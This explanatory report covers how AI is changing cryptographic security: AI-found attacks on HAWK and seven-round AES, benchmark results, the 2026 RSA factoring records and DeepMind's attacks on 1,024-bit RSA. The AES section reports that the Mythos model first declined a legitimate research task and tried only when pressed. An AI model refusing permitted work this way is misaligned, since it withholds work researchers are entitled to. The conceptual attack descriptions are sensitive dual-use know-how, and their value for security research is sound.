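Code can also leak a key through the time it takes to run. In 2025 Aisle, a company that uses AI to search for vulnerabilities, reported such a leak in OpenSSL. On some ARM processors, the time taken to sign with SM2, a Chinese elliptic-curve standard, depended slightly on the private key. An attacker who timed enough signatures might have been able to recover the key. The usual remedy is to make the calculation take the same time whatever the key is, and OpenSSL's developers released a fix in September 2025. Most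 secure web connections were never at risk, because OpenSSL did not support SM2 certificates for them without an add-on.

Switching to post-quantum encryption will not remove this kind of risk, and it means relying on newer code. The security blogger bshastry tested five libraries that implement ML-KEM by giving them the same inputs about 181 million times and looking for differences in their results. An ML-KEM public key contains 768 numbers, each stored in 12 bits, which can hold values up to 4,095. The standard allows only values below 3,329 and requires software to reject the rest. Cloudflare's CIRCL library rejected forbidden values in public keys that arrived separately, but when it read a private key, which contains a copy of the public key, it silently converted such values to permitted ones.

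Reading the code also turned up a missing check in BoringSSL, the library in Google's Chrome browser. Its developers added the check, although only internal code could reach the affected function. CIRCL's developers declined to change their code and recommended storing keys differently. bshastry does not consider either omission a vulnerability, because an attacker who can alter a stored private key has already compromised the system.

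The libraries otherwise gave matching results, which is encouraging for software this new. But the test would have missed any mistake that all five shared, and bshastry used conventional testing rather than a frontier model, so the next AI-assisted search could find more mistakes.

### What attackers have done so far

In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that frontier AI could transform both attack and defence within months. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that by late September software makers had issued patches at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did get into real systems during security tests over the summer, in most cases by basic methods such as reusing exposed login details.

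The record number of patches suggests that defenders were finding many of the flaws first. But three months is a short time, and an attacker might have broken in unnoticed. Patches also protect only organisations that install them. The Record reported that the NCSC had warned that organisations unable to keep up with the faster pace would face greater operational risks.

*UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that software companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, but that experts had not seen a matching rise in exploitation. British officials expected attacks to catch up. On 3 November the head of the NCSC, Richard Horne, warned of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents in the coming months.

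Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers ran security-testing tools, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones, against weaknesses that organisations already knew about. The rise doesn't contradict Horne, because these were not newly discovered flaws. The agency said the tools offered nothing that a typical attacker didn't already have, but AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

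So far, AI has mostly helped attackers to exploit poor security. This threatens a well-run bank less than an attacker with a supply of unknown flaws would, but it could still threaten the bank's smaller suppliers. The IMF makes a similar point about developing countries, where institutions have less money to spend on defence.

### Impersonation and fraud

A criminal can also persuade someone at the bank, or a customer, to make the payment. Banking Exchange's *AI-Driven Cyber Threats Raise Fresh Risks for Financial Stability, IMF Warns* lists automated phishing and convincing fake content among the ways AI helps attackers. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, an engineering company, sent about $25 million to criminals after a video call with deepfakes (AI-generated imitations) of the chief financial officer and other colleagues.

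The banks that handled Arup's transfers received genuine instructions from someone authorized to give them, and the encryption protecting those instructions worked. Nobody has a reliable total for losses of this kind, partly because victims often can't tell whether AI wrote a message or generated a voice.

### How far AI helps the defenders

The IMF notes that closed, specialised financial software is harder for attackers to target than code they can download and study, such as the open-source projects Mythos searched. The most capable models are also not yet widely available. The IMF expects both protections to weaken quickly as AI abilities spread and as models or code leak.

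The better argument for optimism is that defenders can search their own code before anyone else does. JPMorgan Chase had access to Mythos from the start, and developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on many bank servers, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month this autumn. A patched flaw is gone from every computer that installs the update, so attackers must look for another way in. Patching could eventually leave them with little to find, but that depends on how many flaws remain. Aldasoro and colleagues call it an open question whether the rate of fixes will fall again or stay high as newer models find more flaws.

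Defenders have to be more careful than attackers about letting AI act on its own. An attacker loses very little if an AI agent crashes a stolen server, but a bank's agent could mistake a busy payday for an attack and shut down the payment system, causing the outage the bank was trying to prevent. According to Martin, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that this imbalance would probably lead to more AI-assisted attacks while automated defences struggled to keep up.

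The same caution slows patching. A bank has to test an update against systems that may be decades old, and it often depends on a supplier to write the update first. Until the bank installs the update, attackers can use the published fix to find the flaw. AI can shorten the testing of updates, and the IMF expects further gains from using it to catch flaws before software is released. Those gains will come sooner for new programs than for the old ones that many banks still use to run their accounts.

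## What AI has found in HAWK and AES

In July 2026 Anthropic published two new attacks on cryptographic schemes that specialists had already studied closely, both largely the work of Claude Mythos Preview. Until then it was reasonable to doubt that AI could find such attacks. One is on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that nobody had yet deployed, and it ended HAWK's chances of becoming a US standard. The other is on a shortened version of AES and does not weaken the full cipher.

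### What HAWK was

Léo Ducas and three colleagues introduced HAWK in 2022 as a signature scheme that would resist quantum computers. NIST already had ML-DSA for this purpose but wanted alternatives. HAWK was attractive because it is fast, needs only whole-number arithmetic, and has 555-byte signatures, compared with 2,420 bytes for the smallest version of ML-DSA. In May 2026, NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) listed HAWK among the nine schemes still under consideration, of which it was the only one built on lattices.

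A HAWK key hides a square grid. On a sheet of graph paper, you can reach every corner of every square by adding and subtracting copies of the arrows (1, 1) and (2, 3). Suppose the key's owner keeps the arrows secret and publishes only their squared lengths, 2 and 13, and their dot product, 5, which fixes the angle between them. Anyone can then calculate the length of any combination of the two arrows, but not the directions in which the arrows point. To break the key, an attacker must find two combinations that have length 1 and meet at right angles, since these are the sides of the grid's squares. One is three times the first arrow minus the second, which has a squared length of 9 × 2 − 6 × 5 + 13 = 1. The other is the second arrow minus twice the first.

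Trial and error is enough in two dimensions, but HAWK-512, the smaller of the two versions intended for use, has a grid with 1,024 dimensions. An attacker mainly relies on searching for the shortest arrow in a grid, and the best known methods need about 2^(0.292d) steps in d dimensions. Halving the number of dimensions therefore halves the exponent. HAWK's designers estimated that an attack on HAWK-512 would require searches in 452 dimensions.

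HAWK keeps its keys small by storing the secret arrows in a two-by-two table of polynomials, each with 512 coefficients. This gives the lattice extra regularity, and NIST had asked cryptographers to study more closely whether an attacker could exploit it.

### How the attack works

A year earlier, *HAWK* (2025), by van Gent and one of HAWK's designers, Pulles, had shown how an attacker could use the hidden grid's symmetries, which are ways of moving it onto itself that preserve every length. Anyone who could work out a suitable symmetry from the public key could reduce the problem to a lattice with half as many dimensions, which would halve HAWK's security level. At the time, nobody knew how to find such a symmetry.

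Mythos found one by changing signs. The polynomials in the secret table use the symbol ζ. Replacing ζ with −ζ reverses the sign of every term with an odd power, so 3 + 2ζ − ζ² + 5ζ³ becomes 3 − 2ζ − ζ² − 5ζ³. Earlier attacks on this family of problems replaced ζ with 1/ζ instead. In *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, Straznickas and Weis explain how the sign change leads to the key.

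The attacker knows neither the secret table B nor its sign-changed version B′, but some table V turns B into B′, so that B × V = B′. V must satisfy a set of equations whose numbers all come from the public key. The solutions form a new lattice that anyone can compute. For HAWK-512, this lattice has 512 dimensions instead of 1,024, and V is one of its shortest arrows.

The attacker now has to find those shortest arrows. The new lattice is nearly a square grid, with sides of one length in just over half its dimensions and √2 times as long in the rest. In 2023 Ducas published a way of unscrambling square grids that needs searches in only about half their dimensions. Straznickas and Weis adapt it to the new lattice, where the largest search has 257 dimensions. The adapted method returns 514 shortest arrows, and the attacker can pick out V by its pattern of odd and even numbers. Changing a number's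 sign doesn't change whether it is odd or even, so B and B′ have the same pattern. V must then have the same pattern as the table that leaves everything unchanged, and among the 514 arrows only V and its negative do.

V gives the attacker the symmetry that van Gent and Pulles had asked for. The attacker returns to the original lattice and keeps only the arrows that the symmetry leaves unchanged. These form a square grid in 512 dimensions. By running Ducas's method again, the attacker can find the grid's sides and use them to compute a table that signs messages as well as the owner's does.

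Saarinen (2026) points out in *On AI & Cryptanalysis* that HAWK's designers already knew most of these ingredients. Ducas had written one of the methods himself. Mythos contributed the sign change and the observation that it worked with published tools.

### How much weaker HAWK became

| Version | Intended use | Search dimensions, before and after | Estimated total work, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
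| HAWK-256 | Practice target for attackers | 211 → 129 | 2^64 → 2^38 |
| HAWK-512 | Real signatures | 452 → 257 | 2^150 → 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | Real signatures, higher security | 940 → 513 | 2^288 → 2^182 |

In its report, Anthropic gives work figures for HAWK-256 but doesn't say how it counted the work. The figures for the larger versions come from the paper and are counts of the basic logic operations, or gates, a computer would perform.

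Anthropic ran the attack on two HAWK-256 public keys and recovered a working key for each. HAWK's own software accepted signatures made with the recovered keys. The Hacker News reports an expected running time of about three hours and 42 minutes on one 96-core server. The attack is therefore practical against HAWK-256, but that version was never meant to be used. Anthropic did not attempt HAWK-512, which would take 2^108 operations, far more than any computer can perform.

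The larger figures are deliberately cautious. The proof for HAWK-512 allows for up to about four million searches, although one was enough for the first stage against HAWK-256. Using the HAWK designers' rules of thumb, Straznickas and Weis estimate that an attack would actually take about 2^81 gates for HAWK-512 and 2^147 for HAWK-1024. The lower figure is uncomfortably small, but it leaves out memory access, which adds heavily to the work in searches of this kind.

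Even on the cautious estimate, HAWK-512 is too weak to be a standard. NIST's lowest security threshold is the work needed to find an AES-128 key, which it puts at about 2^143 gates. The old estimate for breaking HAWK-512, 2^150, was above that threshold, but the new one is below it by a factor of more than 30 billion.

After confirming the attack, HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme on 29 July, the day after the attack was published. According to The Hacker News, they said that the obvious repairs, such as doubling the key size, would make HAWK uncompetitive. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* now lists it as withdrawn. The attack does not apply to Falcon, a related signature scheme that NIST is standardising, or to ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

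### Who did the work

Mythos took about 60 hours to find, develop and check the HAWK attack, using computing worth roughly $100,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Several copies of the model worked together in a sealed environment with mathematical software and the published literature. One copy found the key idea but rejected it as infeasible. A second copy worked out how to use it, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed that the attack worked.

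The person supervising them had a background in theoretical computer science but was not a lattice expert, and mostly advised them on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. Straznickas and Weis describe the human contribution as mainly directing, organising and verifying the AI's work. They also thank the HAWK team, which Anthropic had told in June about the attack, for helping them credit earlier researchers properly.

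The $100,000 covers a search that succeeded. Anthropic's report doesn't give the cost of searches that found nothing, so this figure is not the average cost of breaking a scheme like HAWK. Still, designing a signature scheme and putting it through years of expert review costs much more than even several times that sum.

Like Anthropic's Mythos, an OpenAI model found a weakness in HAWK. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* reports that an anonymous paper dated 17 July, eleven days before Anthropic's announcement, described an attack on the scheme. Hengyi Luo later identified himself on NIST's forum as the paper's author and said that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had produced it with minimal human guidance. The attack takes a different mathematical route from Anthropic's and is weaker, requiring searches in 385 dimensions for HAWK-512 where Anthropic's requires 257.

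Human researchers were also close behind. On 30 July, Mureau and Pellet-Mary's *Dimension Reduction for SVP in HAWK* reached the same 385 dimensions as Luo by building on research the pair had published with colleagues in 2025. Their method also applies to a wider class of lattices than HAWK's. They found it striking that all three attacks led to nearly square grids with some sides √2 times as long, and suspected a hidden connection. So many researchers were converging on the same weakness that they would probably have broken HAWK without AI, though perhaps some months later and in smaller steps.

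A human attack published in June fared worse. *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues, 2026) described a method that would recover keys in polynomial time if four unproven assumptions held. Saarinen spent two days and perhaps a few hundred prompts implementing it with two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The method makes random attempts until one succeeds. At a toy size of 8, 17 of 2,467 attempts worked. None of 51 worked at size 16, but this is weak evidence because a success would have been unlikely even at the earlier rate. Stronger evidence came from a number that determines how many attempts the method needs, which rose from 242 to 87,330 when the size doubled. That growth is much too fast for polynomial time, and Saarinen traced the problem to the fourth assumption.

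Cong Ling, who co-wrote the attack, accepted that an assumption had failed. He told NIST's forum that AI had outpaced his group twice, because Anthropic's result had also overtaken one of the group's earlier results. He called this a historic moment: "AI has beaten humans at cryptanalysis." That is a fair description of what happened with HAWK, but HAWK was less than four years old, and the problem behind it had received a small fraction of the attention that factoring has.

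### Seven rounds of AES

Researchers measure the security margin of AES by attacking versions with fewer than its ten rounds, because no practical attack on the full cipher is known. A technique that works on a short version may also extend to a longer one.

The new attack is a meet-in-the-middle attack. The simplest example involves a message encrypted twice, with two different 56-bit keys. Trying every pair of keys would take 2^112 attempts. An attacker who knows one message and its encrypted form can instead encrypt the message under every possible first key and store the results in a very large table. The attacker then decrypts the encrypted form under every possible second key and looks for a match in the table. This takes about 2^57 operations.

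In 2013 Patrick Derbez, Pierre-Alain Fouque and Jérémy Jean used a far more elaborate version of this idea against seven-round AES. Their attacker must guess nine bytes of key material before looking anything up in the table. Nasr and Carlini reduce this to eight bytes in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*. A byte has 256 possible values, so the attacker has 256 times fewer combinations to try.

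They do it by having the attacker look up a fingerprint that stays the same whatever the ninth byte is, instead of raw data that depends on that byte. Ordinary numbers offer a simple analogue. If you multiply 3, 5 and 9 by the same unknown number and then add another unknown number to each, the gap between the first and third results is always three times the gap between the first and second. Someone who compares only that ratio never has to guess the two unknowns. AES allows something similar because its substitution step uses an algebraic formula, which takes the reciprocal of each byte in a special number system and then applies a fixed scrambling. Mythos named its fingerprint the Möbius Bridge.

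Computing the fingerprint in the obvious way takes more computation than it saves, so Mythos also devised several shortcuts. Together they reduce the attack from 2^99 operations to between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4, depending on how one counts them. Headlines reported this as a 200- to 800-fold improvement.

Nobody has run the attack in full on real seven-round AES. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic's code recovers the whole key only for a miniature cipher with a 24-bit key. For seven-round AES, the code measures separate parts of the attack, and the total is projected from those measurements.

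Mythos at first declined the task, replying that AES was "the most-studied block cipher in existence" and held nothing easy to find. The researcher pressed it to try anyway and sent three substantive prompts over the next three days, the last a reminder that "we are not looking for low hanging fruit". Mythos produced the central idea after those three days and the finished attack some days later, again at a cost of about $100,000. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) says that the model did not choose to study AES or to publish anything, and treats Nasr and Carlini as the researchers responsible and Mythos as their tool. Nasr and Carlini spent nearly a month checking the model's claims.

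### Why nobody can collect the data

The attack needs 2^105 (about 4 × 10^31) chosen plaintexts, and the Möbius Bridge does not reduce that number. Each plaintext is a 16-byte block, so together they would take up about 6.5 × 10^32 bytes. Storing them would require about 3 × 10^19 hard drives of 20 terabytes each, or roughly four billion drives for every person on Earth.

The victim would also have to encrypt all of it under a single key. The TLS standard advises changing an AES key before it has encrypted about 24 million full-size records, or about 390 gigabytes. The attack needs more than 10^21 times as much. TLS connections also normally use AES in a mode that encrypts a running counter and combines the result with the message, so an outsider who chose the message still would not choose the cipher's input.

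Collecting the data takes longer than the rest of the attack, so speeding up the later calculation barely shortens the attack as a whole. Nasr and Carlini therefore also give a version that balances the two. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* reports that this version's largest single requirement is 2^96.3, compared with 2^99 for the best earlier attack, an improvement of about 6.5-fold. This is a real advance on a problem that had stood since 2013, but it applies to seven rounds, and the best published attack on all ten is no faster than before.

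### How models do on other ciphers

CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 tasks released on 20 July, gives broader evidence of how often AI succeeds than two successes that a company chose to publish. Researchers at Anthropic and four universities built it, mostly from entries to four NIST competitions. Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) reproduces the main results for five models, including Mythos 5, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download.

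| Part of the test | Result across the five models |
|---|---|
| Schemes with a known practical break | Each model broke 65% to 86% |
| Schemes with no known practical break, at full strength | Each model broke 6 to 12 |
| Scaled-down versions of those schemes | Each model broke 24 to 61 |

A third tier contains ciphers in production use, which these headline scores do not cover.

The scores on schemes with a known break are the least informative, because the models' training data may have described the attacks. Every model also broke at least six complete schemes for which no practical attack was known, which is stronger evidence. Two Claude models independently found a way to recover the full 128-bit key of SpoC, an encryption scheme for small devices, using only two responses from the device. Another model found a mistake in the published security proof of KINDI, a post-quantum scheme,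 and turned it into a working attack. Neither scheme became a standard, so few people had a reason to keep studying either one.

Anthropic's Mythos also found a practical attack on six of the 32 rounds of the cipher Serpent. The best published attack on six rounds had needed more than 2^70 pairs of messages. Mythos's improvements to attacks on Salsa20, Poseidon and SHA-1 were smaller, at less than tenfold.

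An individual researcher, Saarinen, also used AI to develop an attack on McEliece encryption, and recovered the keys to five challenge problems that were still unsolved when a prize competition closed in 2024. Recovering one of the keys, for a problem called TII-252, took just over six minutes on a laptop. The 252 refers to bits of security against crude guessing only. The attack relies on parameters that the standard version of McEliece does not use.

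### Green's reading

The day after Anthropic's two results appeared, Matthew Green, who writes the blog Cryptography Engineering, called them "very different in quality". He considered the HAWK attack very meaningful. He found it especially concerning that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough search through known tools, which AI is well suited to do. He thought the AES result was "much, much less interesting", a modest improvement whose size is uncertain because nobody can run the attack.

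Green also saw a difference in how easily others could check the results. Anyone can run the HAWK program and see whether the recovered key signs messages. Experts need weeks to check an attack that exists only on paper, and models produce many convincing results that turn out to be wrong. Computer-checked proofs help, but a person still has to confirm that they prove the right statement. A bank may therefore wait some time to learn whether a new attack with no working demonstration is real.

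He expects symmetric ciphers to resist attack better than public-key methods, and doubts that more AI reasoning time will break them without entirely new techniques, which AI had not yet shown. He is less sure of public-key methods, even older ones such as RSA, because he thinks too few people have studied them to rule out a good attack. The July results fit this view. For about the same price, the same model halved the search dimensions for HAWK but found no attack on full AES. However, these are only two cases, and HAWK is much newer than AES.

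Green was still fairly cheerful, because the world is choosing its next public-key methods now. HAWK's designers lost their place in a competition because of its flaw. If the flaw had come to light ten years after adoption, banks would have had to replace every system that relied on HAWK's signatures.

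## How far RSA and elliptic curves are from being broken

Matthew Green's doubts about RSA are a matter of judgement, because nobody can measure how thoroughly people have looked for an attack. It is easier to measure how much work the known attacks take. In 1991 the company founded by RSA's inventors published a list of challenge numbers, and people have been publicly factoring them ever since. Judging by those results, breaking a 2,048-bit key with the best published method would take tens of billions of times more work than the largest factorization so far. The margin for a 256-bit elliptic curve is even larger. A better method would shrink both margins, and the arithmetic below shows roughly how much better it would have to be.

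### How the number field sieve works

*What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) points out that factoring an RSA key gives an attacker its private exponent. The fastest factoring methods look for squares. For example, the toy RSA key from earlier, 3,233, equals 3,249 − 16, or 57² − 4², so it factors into (57 − 4) × (57 + 4) = 53 × 61.

That was quick only because 53 and 61 are close together. Real keys use random primes, which are almost never that close, but software sometimes chooses them badly. Schneier's *Entries Tagged "RSA"*, a collection of blog posts, describes a 2022 discovery that some Canon and Fujifilm printers had made keys from primes that were too close. A key is also weak if its private exponent is smaller than about the fourth root of the public number, because an attack from 1990 then recovers the exponent at any key length.

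When the primes are well chosen, an attacker has to build the squares by multiplying smaller numbers together. For example, to factor 1,649, an attacker can start with the square of 41, which is 32 more than 1,649, and the square of 43, which is 200 more. Neither 32 nor 200 is a square, but their product is 6,400, which is 80². So (41 × 43)² and 80² leave the same remainder on division by 1,649, which means 1,649 divides (1,763 − 80) × (1,763 + 80), or 1,683 × 1,843. Euclid's method for finding common factors then shows that 1,649 shares the factor 17 with 1,683 and the factor 97 with 1,843, and 17 × 97 = 1,649.

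The trick worked because the only prime factors of 32 and 200 are very small ones, 2 and 5. A sieve searches quickly for millions or billions of leftovers like these. A second stage then picks out a combination whose product contains every prime an even number of times, which makes the product a square. In the record factorization of 2020, the search took 2,450 core-years (years of work for one processor core) and the second stage took 250.

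Factoring a larger number produces larger leftovers, which rarely break down into small primes. The number field sieve, developed around 1990, keeps the leftovers smaller by matching ordinary whole numbers with a second number system that contains the root of a chosen polynomial. According to Hittmeir's *Private key sieves for improved attacks on RSA* (2026), a simpler sieve works best for numbers up to about 300 to 350 bits. The number field sieve is the fastest known practical method for longer numbers.

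Its running time, leaving out lower-order terms, is

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

where N is the number to be factored and ln is the natural logarithm. For a 2,048-bit key, ln N is about 1,420, and its cube root is 11.24. The logarithm of 1,420 is 7.26, which becomes 3.75 when raised to the power 2/3. Multiplying 1.923 × 11.24 × 3.75 gives 81, and e^81 is about 2^117.

| Number | Length in bits | Steps by the formula | Work relative to RSA-250 | First public factorization |
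|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-250 | 829 | 2^79 | 1 | 2020 |
| RSA-260 | 862 | 2^80.5 | 2.6 | 3 September 2026 |
| RSA-896 | 896 | 2^82 | 7 | 19 September 2026 |
| Legacy key | 1,024 | 2^87 | 200 | None |
| Common key | 2,048 | 2^117 | 2 × 10^11 | None |
| Longer key | 3,072 | 2^139 | 9 × 10^17 | None |

By this formula, a 2,048-bit key is about a billion times harder to factor than a 1,024-bit one. Because the formula leaves out some terms, it is better for comparing key lengths than for estimating how much computation an attack would take. NIST's security levels for the last three rows are 80, 112 and 128 bits, which are 5 to 11 bits lower than the formula's results. *New RSA number factored* also gives a lower figure for RSA-260, 74 bits.

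### The records of September 2026

Early on 3 September Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI start-up Cognition, posted a 130-digit number on X with the words "divides RSA-260". *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) reports that a Cognition team used the company's AI coding system, Devin, to build and run a version of the number field sieve for graphics processors (GPUs). The work took about three weeks from the first prompt to the factors and used about 4,900 GPU-days, worth roughly $400,000 at market prices. Lu had said he used "good old paper and pencil". Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* doubted this but wrongly suggested that he had not used AI.

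The next record came 16 days later. Stephen Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, reported it in *RSA-896* (2026), a short post on his own website. The post says that he factored the 270-digit number with Claude on 19 September, and gives its two 135-digit factors. It doesn't describe the method or its cost, but *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that he used idle GPUs. According to Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026), he succeeded by coordinating computing capacity and did not discover a new algorithm.

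*A Scenario-Based Evaluation* concludes that, for both records, AI contributed engineering but left the sieve unchanged, making the projects perhaps four to eight times quicker to complete. That still significantly changes who can do this work. In 2020, a team of specialists needed tens of thousands of machines and several months for RSA-250, and UC San Diego's *New record set for cryptographic challenge* notes that the same team had set the previous record.

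The cost of factoring RSA-260 gives a rough estimate of the cost of factoring longer keys. By the formula, a 1,024-bit key needs about 78 times as much work, which would cost $31 million. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation* estimates $30 million. Several governments and some criminal groups could afford that. A 2,048-bit key would cost about $36 quadrillion, or around 300 times the world's annual economic output. If the price of computing halved every two years, a 2,048-bit key would cost as much to factor in 60 years as a 1,024-bit key does now.

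Anyone could check the answer in Lu's post with one division, and it revealed nothing about how he had found it. If a lab does have a much faster secret factoring algorithm, as rumoured, it could prove this just as easily by factoring one of the longer challenge numbers, such as RSA-2048. Nobody had publicly broken a real-size RSA key by 28 November, according to America 2.0, though a lab might keep such an algorithm secret.

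Claims to have broken RSA have a poor record when they come without factored numbers as proof. The abstract of a 2021 paper by the mathematician Claus Schnorr included the sentence "This destroys the RSA cryptosystem", which a later version left out. A Chinese group then combined Schnorr's approach with a small quantum computer and estimated that 372 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, might be enough to threaten 2,048-bit RSA. The group had factored numbers of at most 48 bits. Schneier recalls that the factoring challenge existed to make people prove such claims.

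### DeepMind's attacks on 1,024-bit keys

On 6 November Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, working under human guidance, had found two weaknesses in 1,024-bit RSA. One concerns forging signatures, and the other factoring many keys at once. WATTBA's *DeepMind* (2026) names the outside experts on the project as Nadia Heninger and Emmanuel Thomé, who both worked on the 2020 record.

The forgery works because RSA signatures can be multiplied together. The signature on 2 times the signature on 3 is a valid signature on 6. An attacker who can get a device to sign enough chosen numbers can combine the results into a signature on a number the device never signed, without learning the private key. The attack dates from 2007, but nobody had carried it out on a 1,024-bit key until September 2026, when researchers did so using 1,380 core-years of computing over five months. That was about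 half the computing that RSA-250 had needed.

Schneier wrote in September that the forgery worked only on signatures without padding, which is not how people generally use RSA. Padding is fixed data that a system adds to a message before signing it, to fill a block of standard size. It hinders forgery because the product of two correctly padded numbers isn't normally correctly padded itself. DeepMind's team showed that padding stops helping once the attacker controls about half the block. In one common format, the threshold is 65 of the 128 bytes (Antipov, 2026, *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*). Schneier's reassurance therefore no longer holds for every padded signature.

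It still covers most of them. A typical signature contains a 32-byte hash, so an attacker controls much less than half the block. DeepMind estimates by calculation that its new method is about 1,600 times better than the best earlier one in that case, but it has not run the method at a realistic size. If the signing device computes the hash itself, as many do, the attacker can't choose the numbers it signs, so the attack doesn't apply.

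DeepMind's agents also repeated the September forgery on the same 1,024-bit key, using a software imitation of the signing device. They wrote about 33,500 lines of code, ran 336 distributed experiments and fixed their own bugs. The forgery took 391 core-years, down from 1,380, and Antipov attributes most of the reduction to better code and organisation. It finished in 3.2 days because the team had up to 300,000 cores. The team estimates that factoring the key outright would have taken 500,000 to a million core-years, and scaling up from RSA-250 with the sieve formula gives about 540,000.

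This is less of a threat to a bank than it looks from the figures. The attacker first needs about four billion signatures from the device, which would take 46 days at 1,000 a second. Anyone with that much access can already get the device to sign false messages. With the forgery, the attacker can also keep signing new ones after losing access, until the bank revokes the key.

The second weakness makes it cheaper to factor keys in bulk. Much of the sieve's work can be the same for every key of a given length, so an attacker can do it once and reuse it. DeepMind calculates that its method cuts the cost of each additional 1,024-bit key about 30-fold, which WATTBA says is relative to earlier methods of bulk factoring. The shared preparation costs about as much as factoring one key. Even if the 30-fold cut were relative to factoring each key separately, at $30 million a key, 100 keys would cost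 about $130 million ($30 million for the preparation and $1 million per key) instead of $3 billion. Nobody has implemented the method yet.

NIST has long barred 1,024-bit keys for new signatures, though systems may still use them to verify old ones. The keys remain in use where nobody has had a strong reason to replace them. Many mail servers still sign outgoing email with them. The 2020 Brexit agreement required 1,024-bit RSA for emails containing DNA profiles, which Schneier attributed to careless copying from an older document. A bank is most likely to find such keys in old equipment and in connections to partners that have not upgraded.

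Kovacs's *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (2026) reports that DeepMind considers keys of 2,048 bits or more safe. They are safe from factoring, but the September forgery work also lowered the estimated security of 2,048-bit and 4,096-bit keys in some uses, according to TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026).

### What a better factoring algorithm would do

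None of these results changed the most important number in the sieve's formula, the exponent 1/3 on ln N. A method with an exponent of 1/4 and the same constant, 1.923, would have a running time of exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/4) × (ln ln N)^(3/4)).

| Key length | Exponent 1/3 | Exponent 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 bits | 2^87 | 2^59 |
| 2,048 bits | 2^117 | 2^75 |
| 3,072 bits | 2^139 | 2^87 |

A 2,048-bit key would then take less work to break than RSA-896, which Weis factored on idle GPUs. Restoring the work needed to 2^117 would require a key of about 7,300 bits, and signing would be roughly 46 times slower. That would be tolerable on a bank's servers but perhaps not on a chip card.

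Assuming that the constant would stay the same favors the attacker. A first version of a new method might need a million times more work than the formula implies, which would bring the total for a 2,048-bit key back up to about 2^95. At the RSA-260 computation's price per unit of work, breaking each key would cost around $11 billion. Only a government would consider spending that much, and few targets would be worth it, but anyone with a 2,048-bit key would have to expect the price to fall.

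In November, the Google papers on the sieve improved only what mathematicians can prove about the time needed for factoring. Faisal (2026), in *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day*, explains that the best proven bound had an exponent of 1/2 from 1992 until Google's AI system lowered it to 1/3. For a 2,048-bit key, the 1992 bound works out at about 2^146 steps, but codebreakers were already using a sieve that takes about 2^117.

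### The collapse of 2013

An exponent has fallen from 1/3 to 1/4 before, on the closely related problem of computing discrete logarithms in finite fields of small characteristic. Discrete logarithms arise in finite fields as well as on elliptic curves. A finite field is a limited set of elements that you can add, multiply and divide. The elements of a field of small characteristic are polynomials whose coefficients come from a very small set, such as 0, 1 and 2, with arithmetic that wraps round at 3. Some cryptographers had proposed building encryption on these fields.

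In February 2013 Antoine Joux found a method with an exponent of 1/4. By June he and three colleagues, including Thomé, had a quasi-polynomial one, which they presented at a conference in 2014. In May 2013 Joux found discrete logarithms in a field of 6,168 bits using less than 550 hours of processor time. The formula for the previous method, which has the same form as the one for factoring but a constant of 1.526, gives about 2^147 steps for a field of that size. The field had extra structure that made the computation easier, but the result still led cryptographers to abandon fields of small characteristic.

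The method relied on a special property of these fields. When arithmetic wraps round at 3, (a + b)³ equals a³ + b³, because the middle terms are multiples of 3 and disappear. Also, x³ − x splits completely into the simplest possible factors, x(x − 1)(x − 2). An attacker can substitute other expressions for x to produce many equations that split in this way. A factoring sieve is slow because it has to search for its equations.

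Whole numbers have no such shortcut. Cubing a sum of whole numbers always leaves the middle terms, and nobody knows a formula that produces the leftovers a sieve needs already factored into small primes. The 2013 methods did not carry over to discrete logarithms in large prime fields either, although those fields are much more closely related than whole numbers are to the fields where the methods worked.

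This explains well why Joux's 2013 discovery didn't carry over to factoring, but it doesn't rule out a different attack with an exponent of 1/4. The exponent 1/3 also appeared first in fields of small characteristic, in work that Don Coppersmith published in 1984, and it reached factoring several years later through new ideas. No similar transfer has followed in the thirteen years since Joux's discovery. That is somewhat reassuring, but old methods can still lead to new results, since Claude's 3SUM algorithm came from a method that had been in print for more than 40 years.

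### Elliptic curves

The best published attack on a well-chosen elliptic curve is much simpler than the number field sieve. The attacker knows the points G and Q and wants the secret number k for which Q = kG. The attacker computes many points of the form aG + bQ, recording a and b each time, until the same point turns up twice. The two expressions for that point give an equation that is easy to solve for k. A repeat comes surprisingly soon, for the same reason that a group of 23 people will probably include two with the same birthday. On a curve with 2^256 points, finding a repeat takes about 2^128 steps.

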